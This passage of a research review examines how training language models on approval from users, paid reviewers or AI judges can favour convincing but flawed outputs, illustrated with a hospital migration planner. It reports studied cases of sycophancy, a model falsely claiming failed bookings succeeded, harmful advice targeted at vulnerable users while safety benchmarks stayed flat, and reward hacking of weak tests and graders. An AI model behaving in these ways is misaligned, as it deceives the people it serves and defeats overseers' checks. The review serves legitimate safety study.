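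Wang also trained models using true correctness as the reward. This raised the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model by 5.4 percentage points, while training on judges' verdicts produced no detectable gain. The half-billion-parameter model didn't improve detectably with either reward, so its flat accuracy under the 7-billion-parameter judge isn't evidence against that judge. Wang trained without a KL penalty, which makes the training harsher than most RLHF.

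*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports a similar pattern with three judges. The share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41.2% to 73.3% during training, while true accuracy did not change. A fourth judge, not used in training, accepted 85% of wrong answers, up from 56%. This supports the earlier suspicion that new reviewers tend to miss the same flaws.

Judges sometimes accepted wrong answers to problems they could solve. In a smaller test, a judge that had to commit to its own answer before assessing the proposed one accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers. When it was only asked to assess a solution, it didn't solve the problem first. People who review a plan without first thinking about how they would do the migration themselves may make the same mistake.

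*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies weak tests, which were also the reward in the programming experiment. It compares models whose training differed only in the tests that determined the reward. In one model family, the researchers examined all 2,821 programs that had earned a reward but failed stricter tests, and found that about half were actually wrong. The same wrong outputs had appeared before training. This is consistent with training selecting mistakes the model already makes, without the model having to discover new ways to fool a test.

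### Other experiments with people

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a replication of the main experiment with human reviewers. The closest comparison is an earlier study, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), in which Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained models from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics, rewarding only correct answers. Contractors given 45 seconds to judge each solution could reliably tell right from wrong before training, but became slower and noticeably less accurate as training went on. The solutions grew longer, solved the same problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible.

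This result contrasts with the control in the main experiment, where training on correctness had fewer side effects. It suggests that outputs can become harder to judge even when nobody's approval affects the reward, because nothing in training keeps them readable. But Kirchner and colleagues report overall accuracy, which also falls when reviewers reject sound solutions they can't follow. A confusing plan is a different problem for a hospital than a convincing but flawed one, since a reviewer who can't follow a plan may at least refuse to approve it.

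In the same study, the researchers deliberately rewarded a model for wrong solutions that a much smaller model would accept. Over successive rounds, people also became less accurate at judging these solutions. If this result holds, errors that fool an AI grader can also fool people, which makes the experiments with AI judges more relevant to human review. However, the result comes from a pilot study whose design the researchers describe as flawed.

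Selecting among a model's samples may be enough on its own to produce outputs that people can't judge. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two programs was correct. They had AI-written criticism but couldn't run the code. The researchers drew many samples from a model, which let them assemble pairs of right and wrong programs that people struggled to tell apart.

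*Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured the outputs themselves. RLHF raised the share of replies with a perfect satisfaction score to more than 80%, but also made empty rhetoric, vague wording, selectively true statements and unsupported claims more common. These changes could plausibly lead people to accept more wrong answers, but the study didn't test this.

A decisive experiment would give the model and its reviewers all the relevant documents, train on those reviewers' own verdicts, and then have other people judge outputs from before and after training. It would need to report both accuracy and false acceptance, because the corrected run suggests that accuracy could improve a lot, but the effect on false acceptance is still unknown.

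## Training on the approval of users and audiences

In most of the human experiments so far, researchers paid reviewers and told them what to look for. Developers can also train a model on its users' feedback, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) says this approach is appealing because the feedback is free, satisfied users are good for business, and the model can learn to suit each person.

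Users are in some ways worse placed than paid annotators to judge plans. A hospital manager who asks for a data migration plan can click thumbs-up before anyone has copied a record. She has a stake in the answer because she wants the project to finish on time. She also wrote the brief, so she may not notice if the plan repeats its mistakes. Stiennon and colleagues trained their labelers and checked their ratings, but nobody does this for her.

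Users also differ in how easily a reply can sway them, and the model can often detect this from the conversation, which may reveal a person's opinions, mood and willingness to defer to advice. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the annotator who will grade it, so training on annotators' ratings can exploit only the weaknesses that annotators have on average. The main exception is when annotators hold the conversations themselves.

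### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of training on user feedback going wrong is the update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on April 24 and 25, 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

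OpenAI trains these models on several reward signals, for such things as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

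An invented example shows how changes that look harmless separately can do this. Suppose the primary signal scores a plan that corrects a false premise 1 point above a plan that accepts it. Three new signals each favor the accepting plan by 0.4 points. If 30% of plans accept the premise at the start and $\beta = 0.2$, the two-group formula from earlier gives these results:

| New signals added | Lead of the correcting plan | Share of plans that accept the premise after training |
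|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.3% |
| One | 0.6 | 2% |
| Two | 0.2 | 14% |
| Three | −0.2 | 54% |

A developer who tested each signal separately would see the share end at 2% each time and might reasonably conclude that all three were safe to add.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It gave no figures and didn't describe a version of the update trained without the new signal, so it's unclear how much the clicks contributed to the problem. The signal wasn't entirely new either, since OpenAI said in its first statement that it already used such feedback to shape its models. It also said that this update focused too much on short-term feedback.

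OpenAI's tests before release didn't catch the problem. Offline evaluations, which run a model on a fixed set of prompts, generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives the new model to a small share of users, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later said this had been the wrong call.

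The A/B test was a poor check on this kind of training. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between two replies, and how much people used the model. Training had rewarded the model for earning such clicks, so a good result was likely whether or not the replies had improved. This is the problem, described earlier, of using the same judgments to select a plan and then to approve it. The expert testers, who judged by a different standard, did notice a possible problem.

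By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It also promised to block future releases over problems with a model's behavior, even when A/B tests look good.

### Sycophancy in later models

OpenAI trained its next major model, GPT-5, to be less sycophantic. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes scoring replies for sycophancy in conversations that resembled real use, then using the scores as a reward in training. On an offline evaluation where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. In early tests with real users, the fast model gave sycophantic replies 69% less often than GPT-4o among free users and 75% less often among paying users.

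The figures from real use are more convincing than the offline scores, because training had directly rewarded a score similar to the offline ones and may have taught the models to satisfy the grader. However, OpenAI called the real-use figures preliminary and didn't say how common sycophancy had been beforehand.

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025 and then restored it for paying subscribers who objected. OpenAI (2026) says some of them needed more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o. *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (The Decoder, 2026) describes the model as known for its people-pleasing style and reports that only 0.1% of users still chose it on any given day when OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. The users who preferred GPT-4o may have valued other things about it too, but a reward based on their approval would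 have favored the more sycophantic model.

It is harder to tell what has happened since. The safety overview at the start of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers seven topics, including cybersecurity and the monitoring of agents, but gives no result for sycophancy. Across the field, the problem may have grown. Gubailovsky's *AI Models No Longer Invent References, but Flatter More and More*, an article in the Russian magazine TechInsider, reports on a Stanford study of known weaknesses in language models. Nearly half of the weaknesses had disappeared, on average 16 months after a paper first described them, but three had become worse, including the tendency to agree with the user.

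### What models learned from simulated users

OpenAI's account describes real users but includes no controlled comparison. Williams and colleagues had run controlled experiments the year before, with language models playing the users. They started with Llama 3 8B, a small open model with safety training, and had it talk with simulated users who rated the conversations. They then trained it on the highest- and lowest-rated conversations and repeated this until the ratings stopped rising. They used Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, which learns from single good or bad labels, because users normally rate one reply at a time rather than comparing two.

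The experiments covered four kinds of conversation, with about 128,000 different openings. In all four, the researchers designed the simulated users so that bad behavior could earn good ratings.

- In *therapy-talk*, users said they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and liked replies that supported them. The model learned to encourage them.
- In *action-advice*, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and those who tried it had a good experience and gave higher ratings. The model learned to leave out the risks.
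- In *political-questions*, users liked agreement. The model learned to agree strongly even with extreme views.
- In *booking-assistance*, users asked for a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that they couldn't see. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to talk users out of the trip, or to carry on as if it had never tried to book.

Before training, the model almost always behaved acceptably, except in some action-advice cases. The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training. Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters developed similar problems.

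The booking task most resembles the hospital's trial run, where the script discards error messages. In both cases, even a careful person can't see the failure, and people react badly when told about it.

### When only 2% of users are vulnerable

Most people probably wouldn't reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a majority of users who gave sensible feedback and a minority who were vulnerable. Even when only 2% were vulnerable, the model learned to behave harmfully with them and appropriately with everyone else. In the main version, the users' background descriptions hinted at how gullible or independent they were, but the result didn't depend on that particular clue.

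The solution to the RLHF objective given earlier helps explain why such a small minority is enough. (The experiment used a different training method, but a similar argument applies.) In that solution, each reply's weight $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ depends on the request $x$, which here includes everything the conversation reveals about the user. The share of users who are vulnerable is not in this formula, so the best reply to a vulnerable user is the same whether such users are 2% of the population or all of it. A smaller share only leaves fewer examples to train on.

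Suppose 1% of a model's replies are harmful before training, and 2% of users are vulnerable. Vulnerable users score a harmful reply 1 point above a sound one, and other users score it 1 point below. If the model can't tell the two groups apart, the average score of a harmful reply is 0.96 points lower than that of a sound one, and training almost eliminates harmful replies. If it can tell them apart, training with $\beta = 0.2$ raises the harmful share to 60% for vulnerable users and reduces it to almost zero for everyone else. Across all users, the share rises only from 1% to 1.2%.

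A developer who monitored the overall rate could easily miss such a change. In the experiments, scores on standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often did not change even when every user in training was vulnerable. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the scores were the same as before training.

A hospital that retrained its planner on managers' approvals could have a milder version of this problem. If one manager always checks the format of the allergy field and another never does, a planner that can tell them apart could learn to convert the field only for the manager who checks.

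### Fixes that failed or backfired

Williams and colleagues tried two ways to prevent this. The first was to mix ordinary safety data into the training. Harmful behavior in therapy-talk fell very little, even when up to 75% of the training data came from safety datasets. But the models did better on the benchmarks, so they looked safer.

The second was to have another language model, GPT-4o-mini, filter out harmful conversations before training. This often reduced the harm, but no version tested was clearly the best. In therapy-talk and political-questions, the filter removed much of the overtly harmful material, but the model still learned harmful behavior from the borderline cases that remained. In the other two tasks, the filter missed many of the subtler problems.

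The veto backfired in the booking task. The model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead learned to raise doubts about the trip, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather. The judge was less likely to object to this, and a user would find it harder to recognize as a response to a failed booking. Similarly, a hospital that penalized false reports of successful trial runs might get a planner that argues trial runs are unnecessary.

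These results show what training can do when feedback is exploitable, but not how many real users give such feedback. The researchers wrote the prompts that made simulated users reward bad behavior, and they call the action-advice setup unrealistic. They also note that studying real users would be costly and might be unethical. The models were small even for 2024, so the exact rates are little help in predicting how a current planner would behave.

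### Competing for a simulated audience

Simulated users can reward bad behavior even when nobody designs them to. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two open models of about 8 billion parameters, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Each model wrote two messages based on each real product description, candidate biography or news article. Then 20 simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini with different life stories, chose the message they preferred.

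In the simpler training method, the model learned to imitate the majority's choice. In the second method, called text feedback, it also learned to predict what the audience members thought of the two messages. The researchers compared each trained model with its untrained version on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles. GPT-4o checked the messages against their source material for false claims and other problems. The table shows the results for text feedback.

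| Task | Model | Win rate against the untrained version | Messages with false or misleading claims, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one example, the trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description never mentioned. In another, it changed the number of people killed in a bombing from 78 to 80. Populist rhetoric, which El and Zou also count as a problem, increased in the campaign statements of both models.

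The paper's abstract makes the effects sound larger. It reports 188.6% more disinformation on social media, a rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts. It omits that disinformation fell for Llama. It also combines results from different training runs. For sales, the 6.3% gain comes from one training method and the 14% rise in deceptive marketing from the other. For elections, the gain in votes comes from Llama, while the increases in disinformation and populism come from Qwen.

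The results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou replaced the life stories with short demographic profiles, misleading sales claims still rose by an average of 18% and populism by an average of 19%, relative to the untrained models. But election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell by about 6%.

These audiences saw only the messages, so they couldn't check claims against the product description. Similarly, the reward models in Wen and colleagues' experiment weren't given the story. El and Zou note that real people could use outside knowledge and penalize invented facts.

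The study also tested one of the trained models on people. Participants compared two pitches and chose the one that would make them more likely to buy the product. They chose the trained Llama model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), almost exactly the rate in the simulation. Training on a simulated audience can therefore make messages more appealing to real people. The study didn't measure whether the pitches misled anyone.

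False claims can't explain much of this gain. Training added about 3 misleading pitches per 1,000, as far as GPT-4o could detect. Even if each of these had turned a certain loss into a certain win, Llama's win rate in the simulation would have risen by only 0.3 percentage points, compared with an actual rise of 5.9. The extra false claims look more like a side effect of training than the main reason the pitches became more appealing.

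### Training on changed minds

A much larger study suggests that the same may be true of political persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 UK adults and 19 language models, covering 707 political issues. The researchers instructed the models to persuade people to adopt a given position. Participants rated their agreement with the position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average, and the researchers compared them with a control group.

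This is different from training for approval. A reply can earn a thumbs-up by agreeing with what the user already thinks, but here a reply succeeded only if it changed someone's opinion, whether or not the person liked it. The developers also wanted these systems to be persuasive, whereas OpenAI didn't want sycophancy. But a reviewer who doubts a flawed plan will approve it only if something changes her mind, so the results may be relevant to how such plans get accepted.

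The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change a person's opinion. They then used it to choose each of the persuader's replies from at least 12 candidates (best-of-N selection).

With two open Llama models, selection increased the average change in opinion by 2.3 percentage points. It also lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points, according to an AI fact-checker whose ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professionals. Selection raised the smaller Llama model's effect on opinions from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with a 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger model. For models that had already been through a commercial developer's training, selection increased the change in opinion by an average of only 0.6 points, perhaps because their replies varied less and gave the reward model less to choose from.

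Training for persuasion didn't always reduce accuracy. Training the Llama models to imitate 9,270 highly persuasive conversations raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 percentage points but had no clear effect on persuasion.

The most persuasive conversations usually contained the most factual claims. Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it more persuasive than telling it to tell stories or appeal to people's moral values. With this instruction, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. But only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

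That version of GPT-4o was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the one from August 2024, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. The two versions differed in training that OpenAI hasn't described in detail, and we can't tell from the experiment which part of it mattered. User feedback is one possible cause, since the newer version came out a month before the sycophantic update.

Hackenburg and colleagues found some evidence that the false claims were a by-product. When they told a large Llama model to make up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. Across all conditions, false claims didn't predict persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. People seem to have responded to the amount of information, and the models got more of it wrong when they supplied more.

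The amount of false information can therefore grow much faster than persuasion does. In the average condition, a conversation contained 5.6 claims, of which 16% were inaccurate, or about one false claim. In the conditions the researchers estimated to be most persuasive, a conversation contained 22.1 claims, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, or between six and seven false claims. The estimated effect on opinion rose from 9.4 to 15.9 points.

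If reviewers of plans respond to detail in the same way, training on their approval would favor a migration plan full of field names, record counts and software versions. Some of this detail would be useful, because a reviewer can look up a field name but can't check a vague promise to convert the data. But a reviewer with twenty minutes could check only a few of the details, and errors among the rest could increase even if the planner wasn't trying to mislead her.

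## Plans graded on paper and plans carried out

Most of the evidence so far comes from answers, programs and messages rather than plans. One group trained a planner on a grader's approval and had experts read the plans, but nobody carried them out. Another group had people carry out AI-written proposals, but didn't train the AI. A direct test would need to train a planner on approval and have people carry out its plans, and no published study seems to have done both.

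### A planner trained on checklists

Goel and colleagues trained models to plan research projects, using a language model with a checklist as the grader. They built the training data from published papers. For each paper, one language model described the problem its authors had faced, wrote a checklist of features a good plan would need, and summarized a reference solution. A second model picked the best of up to three versions and cut the checklist to ten items. The machine-learning part of the dataset has 6,872 training problems.

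The planner, a 30-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen3, received only the problem. The grader was a frozen copy of the same model that also received the checklist and the reference solution. This gave the grader an advantage, because checking a plan against a list is easier than writing a plan without the list. For each item, the grader found the relevant part of the plan and checked whether it broke any of seven general rules, such as being specific, having no overlooked flaws and not wasting money or effort. The reward was the share of items for which the grader found no violation.

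In early runs, the plans grew much longer. A longer plan is likely to mention more items, and language models tend to favor length when they judge. The researchers therefore limited plans to 750 words and set the penalty for exceeding this equal to the highest possible score. They also found the grader too lenient, so they told it to list a plan's weaknesses before scoring it.

The researchers trained without a KL penalty. In trials with a smaller planner, removing the penalty raised the share of checklist items satisfied from 23.3% to 29.7%, as judged by a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4. They read some of the plans and saw no obvious reward hacking.

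### What experts thought of the plans

At the end of the project, 25 machine-learning experts compared plans from the trained and untrained planners for 100 research problems. Three experts judged each pair, with 45 minutes for each comparison. The table shows how often they favored the trained planner's plan.

| Question | Trained planner's plan won |
|---|---|
| Which is more useful overall? | 70.0% |
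| Which better meets the stated requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which proposes a sounder investigation? | 72.5% |
| Which would give better results if carried out to the letter? | 73.4% |
| Which makes it clearer what to do? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible, with fewer unnecessary steps? | 36.4% |

The experts gave the untrained planner's plans an average of 7.31 out of 10 and the trained planner's 7.89, where 8 means a clear plan with only minor mistakes. This is evidence that training on a grader's approval can improve plans, because the experts knew the field, had taken no part in the training, and had more than twice as long as the hospital's reviewer.

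Individual verdicts were less reliable than the average. All three experts agreed on 33 problems, and on 31 of those they preferred the trained planner. If each expert had favored the trained planner with 70% probability, regardless of the problem, we would expect about 34 unanimous wins and 3 unanimous losses. So the overall preference is clear, but knowing one expert's verdict on a pair of plans seems to help little in predicting another's.

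Another limitation of the question about results is that experts had to suppose someone carried out each plan "to the word". In practice, people often drop steps that turn out to be too expensive or slow. The trained planner's plans were less feasible, so people would probably drop steps from them more often.

### What the training grader missed

The plans seem to have become less feasible because the grader couldn't judge feasibility, though they improved in areas it could judge. One of the grader's rules was against wasting money and effort, and its scores for the plans on this rule rose throughout training. Claude Sonnet 4, which had helped select the checklists but didn't grade plans for the reward, rated the plans as getting worse on the same rule. The experts' verdicts on feasibility fit Claude's assessment.

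After about 120 training steps, the overall scores also diverged, with the training grader's still rising while Claude's stopped rising with them, much like the overoptimization curves described earlier. The specificity scores show how this might have happened. Vagueness was the planner's most common fault at first, and specificity initially improved according to both graders. After about step 140, only the training grader's specificity scores kept rising. The later plans contained more superfluous detail, which Goel and colleagues think may have led that grader to score them too highly.

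The researchers chose the planner from step 100 for the expert study, before the graders diverged. The study therefore doesn't show whether experts would have recognized the extra detail in later plans as superfluous or liked it too. The researchers also needed a stronger model as a second grader to know when to stop training. A company training the strongest model available wouldn't have a stronger one, and they say it would need human experts for this.

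Nobody carried out any of the plans, and the researchers list this as their first limitation. They consider expert preference a useful substitute when a planner's job is to assist people. That seems reasonable for a researcher who wants ideas to work on, but less so for a hospital that intends to follow a plan.

### Points for repeating the question

A checklist can also reward a plan for restating what the user asked for. Wang and colleagues showed a language model the questions and checklists from several datasets and asked which items it could infer from the question alone. It could infer 31.3% of the items in the machine-learning part of Goel and colleagues' dataset and 34.1% in the part based on preprints. A planner might earn these points by paraphrasing the question.

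In one published example, the problem is to improve the documentation that language models read when they use software tools. The problem statement and the first checklist item both specify that the method should be fully automated. A plan could state in one sentence that its method is fully automated without explaining how.

Some overlap is sensible, because a plan should meet the requirements it was given. If the hospital's brief requires that no allergy be lost, the checklist should require it too. But a grader may treat a promise to preserve the allergies as if it were a step that preserves them. The general rules offer some protection because a bare promise should fail the rule on being specific. In the trials with a smaller planner, removing these rules lowered the share of items satisfied from 29.7% to 19.8%.

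PaperGym reduces the overlap to 3.7%. It takes each question from a paper's goal and background, and the reference answer from its method and experiments. A small model trained on this data wrote the best plan in 58.1% of three-way comparisons, compared with 28.2% for the same model trained on another dataset and 13.7% for the untrained model. But the two datasets differ in more than overlap, and a language model judged the plans. Wang and colleagues measured how many points could be earned by paraphrasing. They did not test whether planners learn to do this, and they did not carry out any plans.

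### Carrying out the proposals

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) compared expert ratings of research proposals with the results of carrying them out. The proposals came from an earlier study, in which human researchers wrote some and an AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the others. All described new ways of prompting language models, on seven topics such as bias and factual accuracy.

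The organizers had 43 researchers carry out one proposal each, of which 24 were written by the AI and 19 by people. Participants chose topics they knew, then received a random proposal on one of them without learning who had written it. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. They spent an average of 103 hours on the project, and each wrote a short paper about it. Then 58 expert reviewers scored the papers and code, also without knowing where the ideas came from. The table compares these scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, with those experts gave the same proposals before they were carried out.

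| Measure | Human proposals, before → after | AI proposals, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 |

Before the proposals were carried out, reviewers rated the AI's 1.17 points higher than the human ones on expected effectiveness. After execution, the AI's proposals scored 0.66 points lower. The AI's scores fell significantly more than the human scores on all four measures.

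The final difference was not statistically significant on any measure when each project counted once. It was significant on most measures when each of the 181 reviews counted separately, but reviews of the same project aren't independent. So the study doesn't establish that the AI's proposals were worse than the human ones, only that the large advantage they had on paper disappeared once people carried them out.

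On average, reviewers' predictions of the human proposals' effectiveness were almost exactly right. But they weren't good at predicting which individual proposals would score well. The correlation between a proposal's scores before and after execution was weak in most cases, and it was moderately negative for the AI proposals' excitement scores.

### What the first reviewers overlooked

When people reviewed the proposals on paper, they often assumed the experiments would succeed. One wrote of an AI proposal, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". After the experiments were run, almost all reviewers considered how well the method had worked. They also noticed missing comparisons with existing methods, heavy computing requirements and results that might not generalize, problems the first reviewers had almost entirely overlooked.

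Reviewers had also approved of some proposals for steps that nobody took. One AI proposal included recruiting native speakers and cultural experts to rate a model's output, and a reviewer thought this analysis "could be a major contribution". To save time and money, the researcher who carried it out used a language model as the judge instead, and a later reviewer criticized the lack of human ratings. This happened to six of the AI's proposals and none of the human ones. Leaving out those six didn't change the conclusions, so these changes explain only a small part of the drop.

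A migration plan could gain approval in the same way by promising that nurses will check a thousand patients' allergies by hand. If no nurse has the time, the hospital will carry out a weaker plan than the one it approved.

### Why the AI's proposals fell further

These results show how unreliable judgments on paper can be, but not how much approval training contributed to that. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, like other commercial chat models, had been through preference training, but the study didn't include a version of the model from before that training. A model that had only learned to imitate published research might also write proposals that sound more promising than they are, since journals and conferences mostly publish work that succeeded. People who have run experiments may also know better what a three-month project can achieve.

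Another possible cause is the way the AI's proposals were selected. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) reports that the agent generated thousands of short ideas, removed duplicates, expanded the rest into full proposals and ranked them. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that each human researcher contributed only one idea. The comparison was therefore between the AI's top-ranked proposals and human proposals that had not gone through a similar selection.

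The optimizer's curse only partly applies to the winners. In the earlier example, the grader that picked the best of 100 plans overrated it by about 1.77. A second group of reviewers, whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 with that grader's, would overrate the same plan by about half as much, or 0.89. In this study, an automatic ranker picked the winners and human experts then scored them, so the ranking could inflate the experts' scores only if the ranker and the experts made similar mistakes. This seems likely, since both judged the same kind of text, but the study doesn't measure it. The organizers didn't use the experts' scores to choose which proposals to carry out, so the experts' errors didn't affect that choice.

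The people carrying out the AI's proposals also spent less time on them, 94 hours compared with 113. But reviewers found both groups of projects equally faithful to the proposals, and the quality of the code was the same.

To isolate the effect of approval training, researchers would have to carry out proposals that the same model wrote before and after the training, selected in the same way. This would take a lot of time, at about 100 hours per project.

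### Other comparisons of ratings and results

Smaller and cheaper comparisons also suggest that ratings on paper are a poor guide to results. Zhang and colleagues report that in MLRC-Bench, where AI agents try to improve on existing methods in seven research competitions, ratings of a method's novelty had almost no correlation (−0.06) with its measured effectiveness. The ratings could still be accurate, since a new method can fail, but a planner trained on them would learn nothing about what works. *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026) describes another study in which ideas with higher novelty ratings fared worse in hindsight.

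Li and Chen compared 26 pairs of ideas, each made up of a version that researchers had carried out and an untested rewrite. A judge who read only the text rated the rewrite higher in ten pairs, and being able to look up related papers didn't prevent this. Some of the rewrites may have been better. But the versions that researchers carried out had changed in response to real results, and a judge who saw only the final text couldn't give them credit for that.

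AI-written work doesn't always look better at first. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) compares AI and human research in economics and reports that the AI's ideas were rated well below the human ones. A language model also graded how well the papers carried out their ideas. The AI papers came closest to the human ones in writing and presentation (4.58 out of 5, compared with 4.88) and were furthest behind on explaining why an effect arises and where it would stop holding (3.32, compared with 4.20). If the same is true of plans, a reader who takes good writing as a sign of careful thought will overrate the AI's plans.

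The text of a proposal contains some information about how the project will turn out. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) notes that the models best at predicting which of two research ideas will work better are those fine-tuned on past outcomes. Expert reviewers seldom get such training because they usually never learn what happened to the ideas they rated.

### Execution with newer models

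Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and no later study seems to have repeated the comparison between how ideas are rated on paper and how they turn out when people carry them out. The closest is *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which had newer models write research ideas and then carry them out as code. The models worked on two tasks with measurable results. One was to improve the training of a small model on mathematics problems, where the existing method reached 48.0% accuracy. The other was to train a small language model faster.

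Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each wrote 50 ideas for both tasks and successfully carried out a large share of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5's best idea for the mathematics task reached 60.4%. When the models could see the results of earlier ideas and build on the successful ones, the best result rose to 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% that the best student achieved in a Stanford course with the same assignment. On the second task, the models cut training time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7 minutes, while the best human solution took 2.1 minutes.

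Newer models do have ideas that work. But the researchers found the good ones by running them all, without having anyone rate them first. So we can't tell from their results whether a reviewer could have picked the winners on paper, or whether the gap between ratings and results has narrowed since 2024. To compare migration plans this way, the hospital would have to run them on a copy of its records.

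### Do users know which plans to trust?

The reviewers in these studies were researchers judging work in their own field. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied ordinary users, who are more like the hospital manager. Its 248 participants, recruited online, worked with an AI agent based on the older model GPT-3.5 on six everyday tasks in a simulated environment. The agent wrote a plan for each task and then carried it out step by step. The researchers chose three tasks with sound plans and three with flawed ones.

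Some participants could edit the plans, some could correct the agent during execution, some could do both and some neither. All of them said whether they trusted the plan to give a correct outcome. The table shows the results for the 63 people who could neither edit the plan nor correct the agent. The researchers rated the plans from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as sound.

| Task | Plan rating | Users who trusted the plan | Correct outcomes |
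|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2 | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | 3 | 79% | 78% |
| Book a TV repair | 3 | 90% | 44% |
| Change an alarm | 5 | 94% | 95% |
| Book flights | 5 | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% |

Between 79% and 94% of users trusted each plan, whether it almost always worked or never did. Among all users who couldn't edit the plans, trust averaged about 87% for both flawed and sound plans. At equal trust rates, the formula for the flawed share of accepted plans gives the same share as for plans in general, so these users' approval doesn't help distinguish flawed plans from sound ones.

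This may be partly because the flaws were hard to recognize. The currency plan put two transactions into one step, but the agent could perform only one action per step, so it skipped the second. The tutorial had explained this rule, but the plan would look fine to anyone who had forgotten it. The plan for the trip to Japan was sound, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, which people couldn't have foreseen by reading the plan carefully. The credit card plan was flawed on paper but usually worked, so it wasn't unreasonable to trust it.

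He and colleagues expected editing the plans to make people better at telling which ones to trust. It didn't, although 104 of the 121 people who could edit plans changed at least one. On the alarm task, they were significantly worse. Editing improved the currency plan somewhat, raising the share of correct outcomes from zero to between 10 and 13%, but it made all three sound plans worse on average. When people edited the alarm plan and the agent carried it out on its own, the outcome was correct 75% of the time, compared with 95% when nobody edited it.

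Editing also took more mental effort and lowered people's confidence in the plans, without helping them see which plans deserved less confidence. Correcting the agent during execution worked better in one case, where it raised the share of correct trips to Japan from 6% to 23% because users could see which itinerary the agent had picked.

The study didn't train the agent on users' verdicts, but it suggests a problem with doing so. If users approve sound and flawed plans equally often, training on their approval won't teach a planner to produce sound ones. The planner would instead learn from whatever does affect approval, which could include presentation. One participant praised the plans for being organized and clearly structured, while others found them too detailed. Users might find it easier to choose between two plans for the same task than to judge one alone, but the study didn't test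 that.

People do better when everything they need to check a plan is in front of them. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 30 people judged plans for a puzzle in which a robot carries balls between rooms. Half of the plans from the language model GPT-4o were wrong, and participants judged about 76% of its plans correctly. They placed significantly more trust in a conventional planning program, whose plans were always right.

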